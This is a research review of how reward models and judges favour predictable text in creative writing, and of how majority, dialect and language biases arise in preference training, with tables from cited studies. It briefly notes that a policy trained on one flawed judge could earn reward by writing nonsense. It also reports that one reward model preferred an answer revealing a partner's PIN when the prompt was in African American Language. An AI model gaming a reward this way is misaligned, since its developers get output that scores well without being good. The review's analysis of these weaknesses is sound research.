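Dai and colleagues also measured the perplexity of correct and wrong answers during training. Early in ordinary GRPO, correct answers had lower perplexity than wrong ones, so a critic could use perplexity as evidence of correctness. The difference gradually vanished as the policy became just as confident in its wrong answers. With the bonus, the difference remained. A critic's preference for predictable solutions may therefore do more harm late in training, when predictability no longer indicates correctness.

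Both methods rely on a checker to distinguish rare correct answers from rare mistakes. With a learned reward model, giving extra reward to surprising answers that score well would also reward answers that the model scored highly by mistake, so both methods would be risky for open-ended writing and advice.

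## Original writing and the pull of the familiar

No program can check a short story the way Lean checks a proof. A developer who wants original writing has to rely on a learned reward model, a model judge or human readers, and any of them may favour familiar writing.

### Novelty and value

Psychologists usually define creativity as novelty together with value. Random words don't meet this definition because they have no value, and a competent retelling of Cinderella falls short because it has little novelty.

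Typicality measures neither. An original idea may be easy for a base model to predict, word by word, if the author writes it in plain sentences. Spelling mistakes, rare names and abrupt changes of subject make a text less typical without making it more original. The score also depends on how researchers calculate it. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) first measured stories without including the writing prompt. The opening words of any text are hard to predict, so a model's one-word story, "Silence", scored 6.2 nats of surprise per token. (Surprise is negative log-likelihood, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.) Once they included the prompt, the base models' stories averaged about 2 nats per token.

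Nik Khah and Bahreini cite *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) for the finding that generated text gets worse at both ends of the likelihood range. The most probable text tends to be repetitive, while very improbable text is often incoherent. Between those extremes, the relation between predictability and quality seems to depend on the writing and on who judges it.

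### How predictable good fiction is

In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, Sui (2026) gave 28 language models the beginnings of short stories from the *New Yorker* and a set of writing workshops, and had each model write the next sentence. Sui then used the same model to measure the surprise per token of its own sentence and of the author's actual next sentence. The authors' sentences were typically two to four times as surprising as the models'.

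Part of this gap comes from the method, because a model scores its own sentences with the same probabilities it used to write them. The change from base to instruction-tuned models is more informative. On the *New Yorker* stories, the ratio rose from 2.2 to 3.0 for OLMo 2 7B and from 2.2 to 3.9 for Gemma 3 4B, but barely changed for Llama 3.1 8B. A second measure subtracts how probable the sentence would be without the story before it. This measure also separated authors from models, but instruction tuning widened that gap for some models and narrowed it for others.

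Sui also scored the passages with a reward model trained on experts' choices between pieces of creative writing. More surprising passages scored slightly higher. The average rank correlation was 0.07 for human text and 0.11 for the models' text, so surprise accounts for at most about 1% of the variation in ranks, although Sui calls the relation strong in the conclusion. In about a third of the tests on human text, scores rose with surprise, peaked about two standard deviations above the average surprise, and then fell.

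This correlation is small, but its sign is the opposite of what a typicality bias would produce. It suggests that a trained reward model need not favour predictable prose if its labels come from people who value other qualities.

Ordinary readers, by contrast, gave slightly lower ratings to stories with higher perplexity. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected readers' ratings of 200 short stories, half by people and half by AI. Perplexity correlated negatively with ratings of almost every quality, including effectiveness (−0.23) and elaboration (−0.21). The pattern came mainly from the human stories, which the researchers took from a Reddit forum for amateur writers. Clumsy sentences also raise perplexity, so these readers may simply have disliked bad writing.

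### A judge that favours AI stories

The AI stories came from five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A group of 115 volunteers rated stories on 11 qualities, each from 1 to 5. Llama 3.3 70B, prompted to act as a judge, then rated the same stories one quality at a time. Authorship was hidden from both the volunteers and the judge. The table shows average ratings for five of the qualities.

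| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

Readers saw little difference between the two groups of stories. Of 11 qualities, they rated the AI stories significantly higher only on authenticity and elaboration, and the other nine differences could be due to chance. The judge rated the AI stories significantly higher on all 11. It gave every AI story full marks for creativity, so a policy trained with that score as its reward could not have learned which AI stories were better.

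Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but none of the stories came from a Llama model, so the judge must have favoured something that AI stories have in common. That could be predictability, because the judge tended to give lower ratings to stories with higher perplexity, meaning those Llama found harder to predict. This held for all 11 qualities, most clearly for originality and novelty. Among the AI stories alone, however, the relation between perplexity and ratings was very weak and slightly positive, so other differences between amateur and AI writing may explain much of the overall pattern.

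The readers' verdict is also less certain than it looks. Each story had only about two ratings, and 91% of the readers were native Italian speakers who could read the stories in Italian translation. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so some readers were probably comparing AI prose with AI-translated prose. This could have hidden differences in style visible in the originals.

### Two model families followed through training

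Testing only a finished judge model reveals little about why it prefers AI stories. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested one explanation, that the training that makes models write predictably also teaches them to reward predictable writing. They followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo 2 and Zephyr, from the base model through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and DPO. OLMo 2 also has a final stage of reinforcement learning.

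Every version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Because base models can't reliably follow instructions, the researchers gave each judge two stories and the start of a sentence naming the better response, then compared the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They then used a regression to estimate how much the judge's choice depended on the difference in surprise between the stories, with length held fixed.

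A judge that can't tell good stories from bad ones might also show no preference for predictable writing, so a null result would mean little unless the judge was known to be competent. The researchers therefore asked each judge to choose between a story and the same words in random order. To pass, a judge had to choose the intact story at least 80% of the time.

In the table, a negative slope means the judge prefers the more predictable story. The last two columns show how often each judge preferred intact stories to scrambled ones.

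| Model | Surprise of its own stories, compared with base | Slope when asked which is "better" | Intact story "better" | Intact story "more creative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 base | – | −0.057 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo 2 SFT | −9.2% | −0.048 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo 2 DPO | −7.0% | −0.064 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo 2 final | −7.7% | −0.069 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | – | +0.024 | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr SFT | −24.9% | +0.023 | 88% | 13% |
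| Zephyr DPO | −24.0% | +0.076 | 98% | 40% |

The writing became clearly more predictable, and almost all of the change happened during supervised fine-tuning. Each figure in the second column comes from the other family's base model, so no model scored its own text.

Training hardly changed how likely the judges were to pick the more predictable of two stories. The stories in an average pair given to the OLMo 2 judges differed in predictability by 0.40 nats per token. On such a pair, the final OLMo 2 judge was only half a percentage point more likely than its base model to pick the more predictable story. Zephyr's DPO judge shifted toward the less predictable story.

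The test used only ten prompts, so it could have missed a larger shift. Nik Khah and Bahreini calculated with 95% confidence that the shift was no more than 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. The base version of OLMo 2 already favoured predictable stories by about 2.3 points on an average pair, so training could have doubled this preference. Even so, this is the most direct test of whether post-training makes a judge prefer typical writing, and it found almost no effect.

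The design has a serious confound, which the researchers acknowledge. Each pair contained stories from two different training stages. Models from later stages write more predictably, so a judge that liked their stories for their polish would also seem to like predictability. Adding the difference in stage to the regression moved the trained OLMo 2 judges' slopes to about zero, but stage and predictability are so closely related in these pairs that the regression can't reliably separate their effects. The researchers therefore claim only that they did not detect the predicted shift, not that the judges actually prefer more or less predictable stories.

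When asked for the "more creative" story, both base models passed the scrambled-text test, but all five trained models failed it. Four of them mostly chose the same position regardless of the text in it. Zephyr's SFT model chose the scrambled words 87% of the time, apparently because it treated "creative" as "unusual". A policy trained on that judge's preferences could earn reward by writing nonsense.

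These judges were prompted language models, but the same design would work for trained reward models. A researcher could train a reward model from each stage on the same preference pairs and measure the same slope.

### The search for unpredictable stories that make sense

A cleaner test needs pairs of stories from the same model that are equally good but differ in predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried three methods of making such pairs with the final Zephyr model, planning to use the pairs only if the less predictable stories were coherent. None of the methods produced a usable set.

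The researchers first told the model to write a response it would give with a probability below 10%. The stories were no less predictable than before. The researchers suspect that the model wrote melodrama, such as apocalypses and hidden rooms, which a base model may well assign high probability to.

Raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 increased surprise by 0.77 nats per token, but it made the stories less coherent. The two researchers read four pairs without knowing which story was which. They rated the ordinary stories 5 out of 5 for coherence and the high-temperature stories 2, 3, 4 and 4. In the worst one, a map shows a river that "hasn't existed for centuries", and a character then asks why the river is missing from the map.

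The third method paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. The difference was smaller, at 0.18 nats. The researchers read four of the less predictable stories, and two had broken plots. One of the other two was the better story in its pair, and the researchers also judged it more creative.

Across all eight pairs, they preferred the more predictable story six times and found it more creative six times. The sample is tiny and deliberately includes some of the most extreme pairs. Still, a judge that favours predictable stories may often be right to do so, and a study that doesn't hold coherence fixed will count some good judgement as bias.

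Surprise was also a poor guide to flaws in the broken stories. The researchers marked seven sentences that broke the logic of three stories, and only one was in the most surprising quarter of its story's sentences. Openings and odd premises, such as "a deep blue river with no name", were more surprising. Three stories are too few to establish a rule, but in these, a reward for predictability would have penalised the strange ideas more than the contradictions.

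Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, help explain why temperature is an imprecise control. They took a language model's ranked list of possible next tokens, completed the text from each one, and had a model judge whether the result was valid. Valid and invalid tokens were mixed far down the list, so a sampling rule that keeps only the most probable tokens must discard some valid ones or admit some invalid ones. Raising the temperature makes rare valid tokens more likely, along with the many invalid tokens around them.

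The losses compound over a text, so a rule that keeps 90% of the good continuations at each of 20 choices keeps only 12% overall. In one experiment, the researchers restricted the first two tokens to ones the judge had approved, then let the model continue normally. This raised a measure of variety in meaning from 0.25 to 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best probability cut-off. So the model could already begin many more good answers than ordinary sampling produces, but its probabilities alone did not identify them. A typicality bonus has the same weakness because it also ranks continuations by probability, regardless of quality.

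### Stories that readers enjoy

Even a reward model that reproduces readers' preferences perfectly may favour familiar stories, because many readers do. For *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) took ten winning entries from a flash-fiction competition, reduced each to a one-sentence premise, and had GPT-4o write a new story of the same length from it. 101 people compared the pairs without knowing where the stories came from, and in 67% of the ratings they enjoyed the AI story more.

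One of the human stories follows a man drinking on a park bench, and the reader gradually works out that a child called Bella disappeared while he was drunk. In GPT-4o's version, the father clutches his dead daughter's stuffed lion and in the end decides to honour her memory by changing himself. GPT-4o's version is easier to follow and more comforting.

The researchers define kitsch as competent but conventional work that appeals to stock emotions and has little artistic value. Participants understood the word differently. Each chose one of four definitions before rating the stories, and the choice mattered a great deal.

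| Definition of kitsch | AI story judged kitschier | AI story enjoyed more, when judged the kitschier one | AI story enjoyed more, when the human story was judged kitschier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 85.1% | 63.8% | 50.0% |
| Easy to take in | 70.6% | 80.0% | 52.0% |
| Bad art | 31.8% | 28.6% | 90.7% |
| Niche taste | 42.2% | 71.9% | 64.1% |

The first two definitions are close to the academic ones, and readers who chose them usually found the AI story kitschier. Those who took kitsch to mean ease of reading enjoyed a story more when they thought it was kitsch. This fits the idea that people like what is easy to process, which Zhang and colleagues also used to explain typicality bias.

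Klinge and colleagues argue that kitsch is an almost necessary result of how developers train language models. They say that next-word prediction favours conventional wording and that RLHF then optimises for mass appeal. Their experiment can't show this, because it used only one finished model and did not compare it with its base model. It used ten pairs of stories, and the researchers had picked the human stories to include a range of kitsch. They also did not measure how predictable any of the stories were.

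The preference still matters for a reward model because KL-penalised training exaggerates majority preferences. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that writes both kinds of story equally often, a 67% preference for one kind leads the trained model to write it about 1,200 times as often as the other.

Whether this counts as an error depends on what the developer wants. The reward model is working as intended if the aim is to please most readers. But if the aim is work that a competition jury would select, the labels came from the wrong people, and Sui's results suggest that expert labels might work better.

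### Asking for several answers at once

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to get more variety. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for several responses and the probability of each, for example five jokes about coffee with their probabilities.

They reason that a collapsed model still gives its most probable response to every prompt. When the prompt asks for one joke, that response is the most typical joke, but when it asks for a set of jokes with probabilities, the response should be a set that resembles the range the base model learned. They tested this by asking for the names of US states. Direct requests kept producing a few states, such as California and Texas. With verbalized sampling, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities close to how often each state's name appears in a large collection of web text.

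In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as direct requests and raised human evaluators' scores by 25.7%. It recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity, and more capable models benefited more. Users can increase variety further by asking only for answers below a given probability. Zephyr did not write a less predictable story when told to stay below 10%, but this does not contradict the finding, because Zephyr is a small model and wrote only one story at a time.

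The improvement may come mostly from asking for several answers, with the probabilities adding little. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a prompt that simply asks for all possible answers. Their measure, diversity coverage, is the total quality score of all the distinct answers divided by the best possible score. These are the results on a set of open-ended questions, in per cent.

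| Prompt | Llama 8B, 50 answers | Llama 8B, 200 answers | GPT-4o, 50 answers | GPT-4o, 200 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List all answers | 10.0 | 26.1 | 11.0 | 24.8 |
| List all answers, with probabilities | 9.2 | 23.8 | 8.7 | 19.6 |
| System prompt, no probabilities | 8.9 | 24.6 | 7.3 | 16.9 |
| System prompt, with probabilities (original verbalized sampling) | 9.1 | 25.5 | 7.3 | 17.5 |

The plain list did best in every column. Adding probabilities made the list worse but slightly improved most of the system-prompt results. Zhang and colleagues had found that their method, verbalized sampling, produced more variety than simple lists. But they measured how much answers differ in meaning, while diversity coverage also counts quality. Liu and colleagues tested verbalized sampling on only two models, so the disagreement is unresolved.

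Long lists have their own drawbacks. On another set of questions, models drawn at random gave about 14 distinct answers in 50 separate attempts and about 28 when asked to list them all, but average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7. Answers also got worse towards the end of a list. On the set of questions in the table, listed answers were about a third as long as answers written one at a time, so the method suits jokes and ideas better than stories.

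The quality scores in this comparison came from a trained reward model. If that model scores unusual answers too low, diversity coverage will also be too low for any prompt that elicits them.

### Keeping the base model's range of subjects

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, change the training instead. They argue that supervised fine-tuning teaches a model both how to answer well and what to write about. The second is often unwanted, because the example answers cover far fewer subjects than the pretraining text.

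Their method separates the two by giving each text a short annotation z, which lists features such as its topic, setting and characters. The probability of an answer is then

π(y|x) = Σ R(z|x)·Q(y|x, z),

where the sum runs over all annotations. R is the probability of choosing a subject, and Q is the probability of writing a particular answer about it. Fine-tuning should improve Q and leave R as it was.

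The researchers pretrain a model on documents with an annotation before each passage, so that it learns to predict both. During fine-tuning, the model sees the prompt, the annotation and the answer, but the loss counts only the answer's tokens. Fine-tuning therefore puts almost no direct pressure on the model to change which subjects it picks. When someone asks for a story, the model first writes an annotation and then a story to match. In one example, the annotation specified Baghdad and a character called Mir Hussein, while the ordinary model began with a young girl named Alice whose heart was "as vast as the ocean".

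The table shows the variety of each model's stories, measured as the average entropy of eight features such as genre and location. Higher numbers mean more variety.

| Parameters | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Annotation-anchored | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

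This reduced accuracy only slightly, with the annotation-anchored model averaging 62.3% on nine standard tests at 2.5 billion parameters, compared with 62.4% for the ordinary one. In a separate experiment, the researchers varied how many topics the fine-tuning stories covered. The ordinary model's range of topics narrowed along with the data, while the annotation-anchored model's range narrowed much less.

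In original writing, staying close to the language model prior preserves variety, while a typicality bonus reduces it. But keeping the prior's proportions doesn't make a model original, because common subjects stay as common as they were in pretraining.

The method is hard to apply to existing models. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary 1-billion-parameter model with annotations that it had not seen in pretraining, its variety reached only 7.06. They also tested only small models. Most importantly, the method anchors the policy but does not change the reward model. The experiments stopped after supervised fine-tuning, so nobody knows how much of the variety would remain after training against a reward model that gives higher scores to common subjects.

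## Minority opinions, dialects and languages

A reward model may score a minority's answers lower because it averages over people who disagree, giving a single score to an answer that some like and others don't. The language model prior may also contribute, by giving lower initial scores to opinions, dialects and languages that are rare in pretraining text. These two causes can produce identical results but need different remedies. For example, giving each group its own reward model would address averaging, but not a bias that all those models inherit from the same base model.

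### How averaging favours the majority

Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B. A Bradley–Terry reward model fits these labels best when A scores ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, higher than B. This calculation doesn't use text probabilities, so A would score higher even if the two answers were equally typical. Policy training can then amplify the preference for A, and preference collapse can add the reference model's bias.

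*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a company that trains a college-admissions assistant on students' feedback. Most of the students come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If mentioning the grant lowers the benefit by one unit for 70% of students and raises it by ten units for the other 30%, the average gain is 2.3 units per student. But the labels record only which answer each student preferred, so the reward model gives a higher score to the answer that leaves out the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

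With more than two answers, the one most raters prefer doesn't always get the highest reward. Given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average rate at which an answer beats the others. Suppose 70% of raters rank four answers A, B, C, D and the other 30% rank them B, C, D, A. A beats each of the others 70% of the time. B beats A only 30% of the time but always beats C and D, so it averages 77% and gets a higher reward than A. A minority can block an answer this way by ranking it last, which gives raters a reason to exaggerate their dislikes.

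### Reporting disagreement

Distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of scores. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the loss when raters prefer answer a to answer b is

−log Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ suggests that something the reward model can't see, such as a rater's income, affects how people judge the answer. A summary measure, r², divides the variance of the means by that variance plus the average σ². Lower values indicate more disagreement.

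Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The reward model's input did not include which criterion the raters had used. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness and 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected the conflict.

They then judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its score range. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the best version scored the harmful answer higher 13% of the time, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy on helpfulness was only two points lower.

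However, this cautious rule would not help the low-income students. Mentioning the grant has a worst case of −1 and omitting it has a worst case of 0, so the rule would omit it. Reporting disagreement alerts a developer to the choice, but the developer still has to make it. The disagreement in this test also came from two sets of instructions, and it may be easier to detect than disagreement between groups of people.

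### Swapping the majority while keeping the base model

A good way to separate the effect of averaging from that of the prior is to reverse the majority and keep the base model the same. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) did this as part of a larger study, *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers from opposite ends of a cultural value such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six values, they trained one reward model on labels that favoured one side on 75% of the questions, and another on labels that favoured the other side equally often. All the reward models started from the same fine-tuned Llama 3 model.

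On held-out questions, the reward models scored the majority's side higher 83–100% of the time, whichever side that was. This preference reversed with the labels, so the prior can't explain it. The minority was somewhat artificial, though, because each question had a single label and the researchers flipped a random quarter of the labels.

The labels had less influence when the split was 55–45. On questions about tolerating uncertainty, both reward models gave the flexible answer the higher score more than half the time, even when a slight majority of labels favored the cautious answer. The base model's leaning may matter more when the labels are almost balanced, but with only one run for each split, this could also be chance.

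The prior had a clearer effect on the policies. With unanimous labels and β = 0.1, policies trained on opposite rewards both ended up on the side the original model already favoured for four of the six values. At β = 0.02, the policies chose the rewarded side on about 90% of questions. The result at β = 0.1 is less certain than it looks, because those policies put only 19% of their total probability on the two available answers.

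### African American Language

Many Black Americans speak African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar. Researchers can write a text in both AAL and White Mainstream English (WME) to vary its form while keeping its meaning roughly fixed.

African American Language (AAL) is rare in pretraining text. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used an automatic classifier on 12 collections and found AAL in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents, leaving aside one collection that keeps only educational text. These figures may be too high, because AAL speakers who checked a sample found no AAL features in more than half of the texts. Most of the automatic filters the researchers tested were also more likely to keep White Mainstream English than AAL, so AAL is rare partly because developers filter it out.

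Base models assign lower probability to AAL than to WME. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) tested nine base models on reasoning problems written in both varieties. Loss was on average 0.56 nats per token higher for AAL, which corresponds to about 75% higher perplexity. If reward models simply favoured text that base models assign high probability, they should consistently favour WME.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models for such a preference. They used a set of rules to translate 1,843 RewardBench prompts, along with a better and a worse answer to each, into AAL. They also used 2,365 AAL texts that people had rewritten in WME.

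| Test | Texts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better answer | Machine-translated | Accuracy 4 points lower in AAL on average, a significant drop in 12 models |
| Scoring the same text in both varieties | Machine-translated | All 17 models favoured WME (Cohen's d of 0.44 to 1.03) |
| Scoring the same text in both varieties | Human-written | 6 models favoured WME, 9 favoured AAL, 2 neither |
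| Answering a prompt in AAL | Machine-translated | All 17 models favoured an answer in WME (d of 0.34 to 0.85) |

The drop in accuracy can have practical consequences. One reward model correctly preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it preferred the answer that gave a PIN.

The preference for WME is less certain because it didn't hold up on human-written text. Those texts were mostly tweets scored without a prompt, so they differ a lot from what reward models usually score. But AAL-speaking students had rated the naturalness of machine translations from one of the tools at only 3 out of 5, so reward models may have penalised awkward writing as well as AAL.

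Preferring answers in White Mainstream English is not always a mistake. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language (AAL) found a chatbot that used AAL less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

*Rejected Dialects* does not isolate the effect of the prior. The study did not measure how predictable each version was, and it found that preference datasets also contain little AAL, so the labels could be responsible too. It also does not show whether anchoring makes the problem worse. A GRM built on Llama 3 lost 4 points of accuracy, while two plain reward models from the same developer lost 1 and 2 points, but all three had different base models.

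Elle also tested ten reward models, pairing the AAL and WME versions of each problem with the same correct answer. Eight had a statistically significant preference overall, but all the differences were small and their direction depended on the task. On average, the models scored the answer higher after a WME prompt for algorithm problems and after an AAL prompt for logic and planning.

This is evidence against a simple penalty for less typical text. It doesn't show how reward models treat answers written in AAL, because only the question changed. In a separate test, words found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna", scored higher as one-word answers than words found only in standard English, such as "regardless". Those words also differ in meaning, so the comparison is weak evidence about dialect itself.

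### Whose opinions reward models reflect

An earlier study, *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), compared seven older reward models with American survey respondents from 60 demographic groups. Elle used each model to score every answer option to each survey question, then converted the scores into shares with softmax, the formula that turns a language model's logits into probabilities. The closer these shares were to the shares of a group's respondents who chose each answer, the better the model represented that group.

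How closely a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. But the ranking of demographic groups by how well they were represented was fairly consistent, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between reward models. The best-represented groups included people from the American South and people with less formal education. Adding a description of a demographic group to the prompt hardly changed the results.

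The method may favour groups whose members disagree. If a reward model scores three options at 0.1, 0 and −0.1, their shares are 37%, 33% and 30%, so a reward model with no strong opinions looks like an evenly divided group. The consistent order could therefore come partly from converting scores to shares. Elle did not compare the reward models with their base models, so similar pretraining text or similar preference data could also explain the order.

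Later work on stereotypes also suggests several influences. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that leading reward models avoid racial and religious stereotypes but prefer gender and occupational ones. A general preference for familiar associations would presumably favour all four kinds, so reward models may also learn from preference data to avoid the stereotypes that raters notice most. The reward models that avoided stereotypes most strongly even preferred irrelevant answers to coherent stereotypical ones.

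Bias can also enter through the prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) scored identical answers with a Skywork reward model after changing only the race or gender mentioned in the prompt. Scores were higher when the race was white or the gender was male. The answers' wording can't explain the difference, but their likelihood under the language model might, because it also depends on the prompt.

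To isolate the prior's effect on opinions, researchers would need to train reward models from different base models on the same labels. Christian and colleagues did this for agency and communion, but none of these studies did it for political opinions or dialects.

### Comparing answers in different languages

*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether predictability explains a bias between languages. The study used multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 languages. Seven model judges, including GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, compared a correct answer with an incorrect one, one in English and the other in another language. The prompt included an instruction to ignore the language of the answers.

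When the question was in English, most judges favoured the English answer, whether or not it was correct. When the question was in the other language, the results varied. Aya Expanse still almost always favoured English, while M-Prometheus usually favoured the language of the question.

The researchers then compared each judge's preference with the difference in perplexity between the two answers. In the example they plot, where M-Prometheus judged English and Chinese answers, the correlation was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounts for 9–16% of the variation. Even at the same difference in perplexity, the judge favoured an English answer more when the competing answer was in Chinese than when both were in English.

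Zhou and colleagues also used regressions to predict the preference, first from perplexity alone and then from perplexity and language. Adding language improved the prediction only slightly for Chinese, but much more for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba. So typicality, as they measured it, explains only part of the bias, and explains less of it for the languages where we would expect the prior to matter most.

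Some of this gap may come from the measurement. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite the answers in each judge's usual style before measuring perplexity, and they acknowledge that noise in this step could exaggerate the effect of language. Perplexity per token is also hard to compare between languages. Suppose an English answer and its Yoruba translation both have a total log-probability of −20, but the English has 10 tokens and the Yoruba has 40. The log-probability per token is −2 for the English and −0.5 for the Yoruba, so the Yoruba answer looks much more predictable even though the two are equally probable.

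A judge may also favor English because it is more capable in English. Two of the judges performed close to chance when they compared answers in Yoruba or Swahili. That weakness also comes from pretraining, so a bias that perplexity doesn't explain can still originate in the base model. The study tested only prompted judges, and a trained reward model might behave differently.

### When a model can no longer adopt the other view

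A model that favours the majority by default can still serve a minority if it changes its answer on request. Dierking and colleagues found that one-sided training also damages this ability. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on multiple-choice answers from one side of a cultural value, then tested it on new questions. The table gives averages over 12 runs, one for each side of the six values.

| Share of new questions on which the model… | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
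|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the trained side when given no instruction | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Followed instructions to take either side | 88% | 1% | 95% |
| Identified which answer fitted each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The model mostly failed to tell which answer the other side would give, rather than recognising that answer and refusing to give it. More training on questions that asked only which answer fitted which side restored both abilities and mostly preserved the default. This doesn't prove that lost recognition caused the other failure, because the two kinds of prompt had similar wording.

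The damage was much smaller when the model answered in its own words. On a scale where 7 means fully arguing for the requested side and 4 is neutral, its score for the untrained side fell from 6.3 to 5.1. Training with a reward model or DPO also made models harder to steer. The default moved to whichever side the researchers trained, including sides the original model disfavoured, so the prior is not the main cause here. But real training mixes many aims, so this experiment probably exaggerates the effect.

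### Separate reward models and target shares

A separate reward model for each group would keep information that averaging discards. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiment, the reward model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher 4% of the time, but did no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The model trained only on helpfulness labels judged helpfulness best and scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time. A developer with both models can choose how to balance helpfulness against harmlessness.

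Training a separate reward model for each group requires knowing which group each label came from, and raters may not want to reveal their income or religion. A small group also provides few labels. It took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to narrow the gap between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models on freedom and love, so a reward model for a small minority might depend more on the base model's leanings than one trained on everyone's labels.

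Dierking and colleagues propose setting a target share q(s) for each perspective s and penalising the policy, with weight λ, for departing from it. If p_RLHF(s) is the share that ordinary KL-penalised training would produce, the best policy gives each perspective a share proportional to

p_RLHF(s)^(β/(β+λ)) · q(s)^(λ/(β+λ)).

In the earlier example of a 70–30 split over apples and oranges, with a neutral reference model and β = 0.1, the majority view gets 99.98% of the answers. If the target is also 70–30, the majority's share falls to 99% at λ = 0.1 and 83% at λ = 0.9. Within each perspective, the policy still favours the answers with the highest rewards.

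In two preliminary tests, this brought the mix of views on one value closer to its target while the reward pushed the policy towards one side of a different value. The researchers did not test what happens when the reward and the target conflict over the same value, the case that matters most for minority opinions.

### Views that are rare because they are wrong

Many rare views are false, which is one objection to protecting them. Few people write that the Earth is flat, for example, and a model shouldn't reserve a share of its answers for that claim. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

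The objection is strong for factual claims, where rarity is some evidence of error, although TruthfulQA shows that common claims can be false too. It is weaker for values, since how many people write about an opinion doesn't determine whether it is right. It doesn't apply to dialects, because a correct answer is still correct in African American Language.

The objection also does not justify rewarding typical text. A reward model that can recognise false claims will score them low without a typicality weight, which would also penalise true claims and minority values that are equally improbable. A target share could instead protect a false claim if someone applied it to a factual question. Dierking and colleagues use a model judge to decide which prompts should have a target, so avoiding this error depends on whether the judge can distinguish disagreements about values from factual mistakes.
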